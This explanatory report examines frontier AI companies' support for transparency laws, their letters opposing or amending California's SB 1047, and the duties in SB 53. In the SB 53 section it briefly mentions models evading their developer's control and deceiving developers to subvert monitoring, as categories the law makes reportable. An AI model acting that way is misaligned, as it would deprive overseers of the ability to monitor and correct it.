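# Why frontier AI companies backed transparency laws first, and how their motives have been judged

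## What is transparency-first regulation, and what are the alternatives?

Transparency-first regulation of artificial intelligence begins by requiring developers to publish their safety plans, test results and serious incidents, and leaves stricter duties for later. It applies to frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Legislators usually identify them by revenue and by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

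Between 2024 and 2026, several frontier AI companies supported transparency-first laws, while some of them fought bills built on other principles. The most open supporter was Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. On its policy page, Anthropic says it has advocated the EU Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It also acknowledges there that transparency alone is insufficient against the most serious risks. Several companies had opposed a more demanding California bill, SB 1047, before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

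Some critics explain this record as an attempt to get rules too expensive for smaller rivals, and others as an attempt to prevent strict rules by offering weak ones. Both charges depend on what else a legislature could have done. The main options are disclosure, liability, independent audit and government approval, and actual bills often combine them.

To compare the options, suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it gives some help with cyberattacks. Moderately skilled intruders get into a test network faster with the model than without it, but the model cannot carry out the whole attack alone.

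### Disclosure

A disclosure law requires developers to publish documents, usually a safety framework and system cards. The framework explains how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and describes its tests, capabilities and safeguards. Some material may go to the government in confidence. For models that companies use internally, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers report on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They intend the list both for public system cards and for the private periodic reports that SB 53, RAISE and the EU Code require.

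In the imagined case, the developer compares its result with the threshold in its own framework and takes whatever step the framework promises. It reports the finding in the system card and decides for itself whether to release the model. Customers, outside researchers and legislators judge that decision. A public authority checks only that the documents exist, that they are truthful and, under some laws, that the developer followed them. It can penalise a false report before any harm happens, but it cannot block a release because of a bad test result. The authority needs to know little about the risk in advance, since the developer chooses the tests and thresholds.

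That last feature is the main argument for starting with transparency. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in September 2024, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe their approach as "trust but verify". They think the science of evaluating AI is too immature to support confident rules, so they recommend policies that generate evidence for better rules later. They took no position on any particular bill. They also warn, citing the early internet, that early governance choices can create lasting path dependence. This complicates the case for starting with disclosure, because a disclosure law may lead to a stricter one or may instead set the pattern of regulation for years.

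People may also be unable to use what the companies publish. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which covers training data disclosure, cites the argument that such duties may be feasible and cheap to adopt without giving consumers any protection they can act on. The imagined system card has the same weakness, because a hospital's network manager who reads that a model speeds up intrusions cannot stop criminals from using it.

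### Liability

Liability is a developer's legal duty to pay for harm that its model causes or contributes to. It doesn't require any particular test or document. Suppose the developer releases the model, a criminal group uses it to break into the hospital's network, and the hospital sues. A court decides, after the harm, whether the model contributed to it and, under a negligence rule, whether the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer can be liable even if it took reasonable care. The test result from before release becomes evidence that the company knew of the risk. Officials don't need to know about the risk in advance, because the prospect of paying damages gives the developer, which knows its model best, a reason to weigh the danger itself.

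The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) gives the standard account of when liability works. It considers four factors: whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm in full, whether the firm would be sued at all, and what liability and regulation each cost to run. If the firm knows more, that favours liability. If the harm could be very large or untraceable, that is a reason not to rely on liability alone.

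Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model carries a 1 per cent chance of an attack that does $20 billion of damage, and that a $50 million safeguard would remove that chance. The expected harm is $200 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. But if victims trace the attack and sue only half the time, and the company can pay at most $5 billion, its expected bill is 0.01 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $25 million. A company that considered only its own costs would skip the safeguard.

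Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, weighs that weakness against regulators' lack of knowledge about the risk, and finds that society generally does best to use both liability and regulation. For AI, disclosure also supports liability, because published test results make it easier for a victim to prove what the developer knew. Legislators can also let a public authority sue over inadequate precautions before anyone is harmed, a power known as pre-harm enforcement.

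Economics also offers some support for companies that ask for protection from lawsuits in return for following a rule. Courts make mistakes, and Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that unpredictable litigation discourages useful activity. They would have the state set safety standards beforehand and let compliance reduce a firm's liability, or in some situations remove it. But their argument assumes a standard for how safe a firm must be, and a duty to publish does not set one, so the argument does not easily extend to liability protection granted for disclosure alone.

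### Independent audit

An audit law requires the developer to give an independent evaluator access to its model, its records or both. In the imagined case, the evaluator might repeat the intrusion tests with its own staff and find that the model gives more help with intrusions than the company reported. Or it might check only whether the company did what it promised in its safety framework.

An audit can check whether a company kept its own promises or whether its model is safe enough. The first requires little more prior knowledge than disclosure does, while the second requires an agreed standard and tests that measure the right thing. Audits may take place before release or every year, and legislators must specify in the statute whether a bad finding leads to publication, a report to an authority, or an order to fix the problem. Without such a provision, an audit adds only credibility to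 what disclosure already provides.

Bommasani and colleagues favour third-party assessment alongside disclosure, with legal safe harbours for evaluators. They also mention bills discussed in Illinois and New York in 2025 that combined published safety protocols with annual audits. Support for "transparency" can therefore mean support for a law with or without outside checks.

### Government approval

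Under an approval regime, which many writers call licensing, a company may not release a model, or sometimes even train it, until an authority gives permission. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes such a scheme in detail, based on the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would first apply for authorisation, with estimates of the model's likely capabilities and proof of security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to meet each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would rule on the results. A successful model would receive a document stating its conditions of use, and monitoring would continue after release.

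For the developer with the cyber result, that list would presumably include a limit on how much a model may help with intrusions. If the model exceeded the limit, the company could not sell it until new safeguards brought the figure down. The regulator would make this judgment before any harm occurred. It would have to know how much help is too much and which experiment would reveal it, which is more than any other arrangement requires. *Certified Safe* lists both requirements among the five main difficulties of this approach, along with companies using unapproved models internally, thresholds that catch harmless models, and the burden on innovation.

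Stanford HAI's policy brief *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023) warns that licensing would need a dedicated agency and testing standards that could take years to establish, and that at worst it would concentrate the market in a handful of well-resourced companies. The brief draws on *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), which compares licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing and finds that many of the same concerns apply to those too.

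The political objection, made by David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, is that a regulatory agency would create long queues of models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that restaurants and carmakers still compete under safety rules. The federal government has so far sided with Sacks. According to a Hoover Institution paper, an executive order of June 2026 invited developers to share models voluntarily with federal evaluators and ruled out being read as authorising mandatory licensing or preclearance.

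The history of drug approval in the United States gives some support to the idea of starting with light rules, because the system grew in stages. As *Certified Safe* recounts, an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress then required evidence of safety before sale, but gave the regulator only 60 days to object to a drug. Stronger rules followed in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. Both changes came after people had been hurt, a pattern that advocates of AI regulation hope to avoid.

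### Regulatory capture and its two forms

Regulatory capture is regulation shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Scholars disagree about how much an accuser must show. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of capture as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. That definition covers nearly all successful lobbying, including lobbying by safety groups. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) propose a stricter test. An accuser should offer an account of the public interest that others can dispute and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser should also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited does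 not meet this test.

The higher bar is more useful for judging AI companies, since nobody disputes that they lobbied. Without it, an industry can be blamed for a decision on too little evidence. For example, historians commonly blamed incumbent broadcasters for the US Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to widen the broadcast spectrum, a decision that limited competition. Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* reports that a closer look found essentially no evidence for that explanation, and that listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision.

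Regulatory capture is nevertheless easy to imagine in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* points to rapid innovation, concentrated resources and officials who know less than the companies and must ask them for expertise. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture need not involve corruption, and cites the danger of capture to argue against a central AI regulator.

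In entry-barrier capture, incumbents seek heavy rules that competitors cannot afford to meet. An AI company with this aim would welcome costly tests or licences for everyone, because its large revenues could absorb the expense more easily than a start-up's. Sacks accuses Anthropic of this. According to Kahn, he thinks the company uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily meet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tries to design proposals that slow frontier developers and favour smaller ones, and that many of the rules it backed exempt firms below a revenue or training-cost threshold.

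In corrosive capture, by contrast, firms make regulation weaker than the public interest would recommend. One way they can do this is through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Carpenter and Moss give the example of two federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their mortgage laws to federal thrifts and national banks. They think industry pressure to weaken regulation is probably much more common today than efforts to expand it.

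A company can also support a weak law to prevent a stronger one. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, that this supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would shield the railroads from hostile legislation. An AI company that reasoned like Olney would back requirements to publish information, oppose liability and approval requirements, and then cite the new law as a reason not to regulate further. Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is evidence only of what one interested lawyer expected, not of how the commission behaved.

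Capture also comes in degrees. In the simplest version of Moss and Carpenter's scheme, capture is weak while a rule's benefits exceed its costs plus what capture takes away, and strong once they fall below that total. This compares the rule with having no regulation at all. That test is too easy for the light-rule charge against AI companies, because a transparency law can be better than nothing and still worse than the law it displaced.

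### The good-faith reading

A company may back disclosure because it thinks disclosure is right for now. If nobody knows how much help with cyberattacks is too much, an approval regime would make a guess legally binding, whereas published results would help people find out. The company may also want its competitors bound to practices it already follows, so that it doesn't lose customers by being cautious. A company acting in good faith for these reasons can be expected to ask for stricter duties as knowledge improves, even if they are expensive for it.

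A company's executives can believe the danger is real and also notice that a publication law would change little for them, because they already publish. Companies also differ. A developer that lets anyone download its model has more to fear from liability than one that can withdraw access, because it cannot recall the copies.

Support for a first transparency law is therefore weak evidence about motive, because a company might back one either in good faith or to forestall something stricter. The two motives lead to different behavior only when the company has to respond to new evidence or a tougher bill. A company might also support heavy rules either in good faith or to burden rivals, and how those rules treat small firms is better evidence of its motive. The expectations in the table below assume that each motive acts alone. A "federal floor" is a federal law that overrides only weaker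 state laws.

| | Heavy rules to burden rivals | Light rules to forestall strict ones | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Wide, with small firms and open models included | Narrow, or wide only where duties are trivial | Follows risk; exempts small firms whose models pose little danger |
| **Strictness** | Costly tests, licences or audits | Publication, with little outside checking | Modest at first, with a route to stricter duties |
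| **Liability** | Tolerates liability or insurance that only large firms can carry | Opposes it, or seeks a shield in return for disclosure | Accepts it for carelessness; any shield requires a real safety standard |
| **Preemption** | One demanding national regime without exemptions | Federal override of stricter state laws, with little in their place | A federal floor, or override in return for equally strong federal duties |
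| **Response to new evidence** | Seeks more duties whether or not the evidence supports them | Resists new duties and points to the existing law | Seeks stricter duties when danger grows, and drops those that prove useless |

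## What did the companies oppose in SB 1047?

SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, combined several of the options described above. It would have required developers to publish safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care against disasters, and it would have let the state's Attorney General sue them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it a month later.

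Because the bill had many parts, companies could oppose it for different reasons. Their letters to legislators are therefore better evidence of what each company wanted than its opposition alone.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing power cost more than $100 million. If a covered model was fine-tuned, or trained further on additional data, the result counted as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute figures but not the dollar figures.

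The developer's duties concerned "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. Other harms of similar severity counted too. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

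Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework. The protocol had to set out tests for critical harm, the conditions for a shutdown, and requirements precise enough for an outsider to check. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety, and then follow it. The shutdown duty covered only training and copies under the developer's control, not copies that others had downloaded.

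The bill would have required a developer, before releasing a model, to assess whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer's compliance every year, and the developer would have published a redacted version of the report. Developers would also have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General.

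To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models, whether the developer followed it, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The bill made none of these factors conclusive.

The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but the main civil penalties applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. These penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could have been about $10 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, or an injunction, a court order to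 do or stop doing something, which was available even if no one had yet suffered harm.

SB 1047 did not require developers to get official approval before training or releasing a model, and a developer's first statement of compliance was due up to 30 days after the model came out. The developer in the earlier cyberattack example would have had to consider whether its model's help could materially enable an attack large enough to meet the bill's definition. If it judged the remaining risk reasonable, it could have released the model, and an Attorney General who disagreed would have had to persuade a court.

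The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition against SB 1047, objected that the bill's earlier, stricter March text required a "positive safety determination" before a developer could start training a covered model (CalChamber, 2024), though the developer would have made that determination itself.

### Anthropic asked for liability after harm

In a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) took a position it called "support if amended", meaning it did not support the bill as it stood. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state policy lead, wanted to keep what he called the bill's safety core: frontier developers should have a safety plan, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work.

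Dempsey mainly objected to pre-harm enforcement. The July version of the bill required companies to have a protocol with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, and it let the state sue for large penalties over an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred. Dempsey argued that nobody yet knew which measures worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the company's own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. He thought the state might get the standards wrong and lock the industry into poor practices.

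Dempsey also opposed the Frontier Model Division, a new agency that would have set the standards, because it would have a broad and vague mandate and no experience building frontier models. He wanted to delete provisions he thought did little to prevent catastrophes, such as identity checks on cloud customers and rules on the pricing of computing power.

Anthropic proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with a requirement that each developer publish a protocol, whose contents the developer would decide. The state could still act before harm if a developer had no protocol, failed to follow it or lied about it, or if there was an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a protocol that fell short of best practice materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had partly caused the disaster. Dempsey argued that a laptop maker cannot realistically stop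 a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train its model to refuse. The AI developer therefore has a duty, in Dempsey's view, to look into such uses and take reasonable measures against them.

Anthropic asked for liability after harm to replace most enforcement before harm, and it did not ask for protection from existing law in return, so it is wrong to say that all the companies opposed liability as such. Its argument matches one of Shavell's reasons for favouring liability, that the firm knows more about the risk than the regulator does.

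But his warning about harms too large for a firm to pay for also applies here, because a catastrophe as the bill defined it could easily cost more than a developer has. Developers would also have played a large part in setting the best practices by which courts later judged them. Anthropic's position is consistent with a sincere belief that early standards would be wrong. That position would also have postponed most of the legal consequences of a weak protocol until after a disaster, if one happened.

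### What the amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee amended the bill in mid-August. Wiener told the technology site TechCrunch that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. The report, by Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, adds that the changes gave the state less power over AI companies. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists new versions on 19 and 22 August. The final text gave Anthropic some of what it had asked for:

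| Anthropic's request in July | Adopted? | What the final text did |
|---|---|---|
| Limit action before harm to missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risk | Partly | Tied the main penalties to harm or an imminent threat, but allowed an injunction over any violation |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Yes | Listed it first among four factors |
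| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Partly | Abolished it, but had the Government Operations Agency set binding audit rules and issue guidance, both subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models |
| Remove references to perjury | Yes | Kept a signed compliance statement without the perjury clause |
| Delete the rules on uniform pricing | Yes | Contained no such rules |
| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy, and require secure storage instead | Partly | Named neither |
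| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Partly | Added the $10 million minimum |
| Delete the identity checks on cloud customers | No | Kept them |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | No | Covered contractors and a wide range of reports |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | No | Kept the 72-hour deadline |
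| Remove the open-ended category of critical harm | No | Kept it |

On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) described it as halfway between the original and the version the company had proposed, and judged that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so the letter was not an endorsement, but it was far from opposition. He expected the burden on companies like Anthropic to be manageable and thought the thresholds would largely exempt smaller ones.

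Amodei counted the link between a developer's protocol and its liability among the bill's main benefits. His remaining concerns were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. The Attorney General could still seek an injunction at any time, and auditors would have to measure compliance with a vague duty of reasonable care under rules set by a state agency. Removing audits was not among the requests in the July letter, and Amodei now named third-party auditors as one way to make regulation adaptable. He thought detailed rules might make sense once best practices were better established, perhaps in as little as two or three years.

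Anthropic considered transparency essential in 2024, but in the August letter Amodei also argued against relying on it alone. If the law required only transparency, he wrote, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face only public disapproval. He wanted the law to add "harder incentives", and suggested stronger liability for catastrophes, private regulators with a stake in preventing them, or regulation through insurance.

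When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's 2025 bill, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had plagued SB 1047. That description fits the July version of SB 1047 better than the final one. In August 2024, Amodei had praised the amended bill for requiring companies to adopt a protocol while letting them decide its details.

### OpenAI objected to state regulation

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, sent the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom, and based nearly its whole case on who should regulate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, for which federal agencies have the expertise. He wrote that if states competed for the few specialists, they would spread that expertise too thinly. He preferred federal policy to a "patchwork of state laws" and warned that the bill could slow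 innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

Kwon's letter mentions the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, but only as examples of a state doing work that he thought belonged to the federal government. He did not criticise what the protocols required, mention liability or audits, or propose amendments. Wiener replied in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill. That is fair as far as the bill's contents go, since Kwon's objection would have applied to almost any state law on catastrophic risk.

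So the letter is poor evidence that OpenAI opposed liability, but it is better evidence of the company's view of binding rules in general, because Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported instead. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, and the other two would have widened access to research computing and paid for AI education. Kwon also cited voluntary commitments made to the White House. None of these measures, as he described them, would have put a new legal duty on frontier developers.

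A company can sincerely prefer national rules. Amodei also thought federal regulation might be best in theory, but he told Newsom he feared Congress would not act in time. Wiener gave the same reason for legislating in California. If they were right, following OpenAI's advice in 2024 would have left frontier developers with no binding safety law of this kind.

### Meta and Google on standards and open models

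Meta did object to liability. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024, when the bill still had its stronger penalties. He argued that the bill would effectively make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, and that this risk would discourage them from keeping their technology open-source, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). Meta had more reason than most to worry because anyone could download its Llama models, and people had done so more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

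Sherman also attacked the testing requirements. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes his complaint that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that government and industry were still working out which benchmarks to use. Anthropic raised a similar objection, but it wanted to rely on liability while standards were still undeveloped, whereas Meta opposed the liability as well.

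The AI Alliance, an industry coalition that included Meta and IBM, argued that developers have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports that the group thought the bill would penalise companies for opening up their models. After the bill was amended, the trade association CCIA (2024) published a coalition letter asking Newsom to veto it. The coalition still objected that developers would be liable for any potential harm from a model built on theirs, whatever third parties had done to it.

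The final text supports part of this objection. It required a developer to assess what people might do to the model after release, and it extended the developer's duty of care to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software and some fine-tuned versions. Because Meta could not recall downloaded copies, reasonable care would have required more foresight from Meta than from a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

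But the coalition overstated the extent of the liability. The bill required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of critical harms that the model itself caused or materially enabled, so a developer would not have been responsible for every harm involving a descendant of its model. Wiener had also narrowed the rules that affected open models. Anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a model, using compute above the threshold, would have become the developer of the resulting model and taken on the duties for it.

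Google claimed in its letter to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, but did not identify in that sentence which clause would cause this. The Markup also notes that the larger companies, Meta, Microsoft and Google, said little about the whistleblower protections in their lengthy letters. Of the AI developers whose letters are described here, only Anthropic made a detailed case for narrowing those protections.

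Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, thought liability explained the industry's reaction. He told The Markup that other American producers already faced such standards, but that "liability is alien to tech". His explanation fits Meta well but not Anthropic, and OpenAI's letter does not support it.

### Andreessen Horowitz attacked nearly every part

The most thorough attack came from an investor. In a letter of 2 August, before the main amendments, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, went through the bill almost clause by clause. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, made these objections:

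- The thresholds were arbitrary and would soon catch start-ups, especially those that fine-tuned other companies' models.
- Officers would have to certify uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and so would fill their statements with every risk a lawyer could imagine.
- Penalties of 10 and 30 per cent, together with orders to shut down or delete a model, went well beyond existing tort law, the law of civil wrongs.
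- Auditors had no agreed measures of safety to apply, and public records requests might expose confidential material.
- "Reasonable assurance" was too vague, and the shutdown duty would create a weakness that hackers could exploit.

He added that the bill unconstitutionally interfered with interstate commerce and duplicated laws against weapons and cyberattacks. He wrote that large software firms had "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while start-ups would have to pay for outside counsel. He was arguing that strict rules help incumbents, though some of the largest incumbents also opposed the bill.

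The evidence on thresholds is weaker than the letter suggests. Ramaswamy claimed that at least three models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, naming Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and probably OpenAI's GPT-4. But that threshold applied to computing power used to fine-tune a model the bill already covered, and these three were original models, for which the threshold was 10^26 FLOP. He also pointed out that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million to fund training, but the bill counted the compute cost of a single model, not a company's total funding.

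Other objections had more substance, and the legislature addressed several of them. The final text dropped the perjury clause, replaced "reasonable assurance" with reasonable care, and set the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. It also exempted protocols and audit reports from public records requests and limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. It kept the audits and the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction. Redrafting individual clauses could not have resolved Ramaswamy's broadest complaint. He objected to regulating developers before they sell anything, and wrote that American law had normally begun when a technology reached consumers.

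### Employees who supported the bill

Some employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. Two former OpenAI researchers also wrote a letter criticising the company's opposition to the bill and its approach to safety, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024).

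Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI's governance research staff earlier in 2024, told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal safety rules required. He believed that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. His account is one former employee's allegation, but it illustrates how a company may publish a good procedure and still ignore it under commercial pressure. Outsiders then depend on auditors or employees to find out.

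### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection was that it selected models by size and cost instead of by the danger they posed. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model.

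Newsom feared that the thresholds would miss dangerous small models, whereas Andreessen Horowitz feared that they would catch too many small companies. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, provided that it rested on evidence and science. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

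In his veto message, Newsom did not criticize the bill's provisions on liability, audits or the Attorney General's powers, so the message does not show that he accepted the companies' objections to them. He did stress that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and that regulation should not needlessly hold the technology back. The message also does not show that lobbying had no effect, since a governor need not list every reason for a veto. Critics later argued that the industry had weakened or blocked the bill to avoid strict rules, but the message alone is not enough evidence for that charge. Newsom promised to keep working on legislation, and after the veto he convened the group of experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

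## Which transparency laws did the companies support in 2025?

California and New York enacted transparency laws for frontier developers in 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, in September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before its final passage, and no other frontier developer appeared on the official list of supporters. More companies signed the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice that summer, but the Code was a way to comply with an existing EU law.

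### How liability and audits dropped out

California's change of approach began with the expert report that Newsom had requested. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report mostly recommended policies like those he had just vetoed, but contained no serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener based SB 53 on the report and built the bill around disclosure.

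Transformer found tech companies less vocal than in 2024 but "still quietly pushing back" against a much weaker bill. Wiener was negotiating with opponents in late August, as Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported, and new amendments appeared on 5 September. An analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), explains that the bill had become narrower since the committee's earlier vote "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, the amendments:

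- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030
- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million
- ended the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covered
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections
- made risk assessments of internally used models confidential.

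The proposed audits were modest. The committee's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53*, describes annual checks on whether developers followed their own safety protocols, delayed until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The expert report had favoured third-party assessment, so removing the audits moved the bill away from the report and towards what the bill's opponents wanted. The committee attributed the cuts to the opposition in general and did not link each one to a particular company.

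The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The Senate accepted the amended version the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September and called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

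### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Later fine-tuning by the same developer counts towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

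The duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that people could find in a similar form elsewhere does not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share price.

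Under this definition, expert help to a human weapon-maker counts, but a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. In the earlier example, the developer's model helped intruders but could not carry out a whole attack alone. That risk seems to fall outside SB 53, so the developer might not have to report the test result. SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess that risk.

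A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the risks of using its models internally, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). The act sets no minimum standard for any of these. As the Assembly committee put it, developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. They must review the framework every year. They can weaken it, but they must publish any materially changed version, with their reasons, within 30 days.

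All frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The report covers matters such as intended uses, supported languages and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose.

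Frontier developers of any size have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to that office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been hurt. From 2027, the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

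The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a report contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees.

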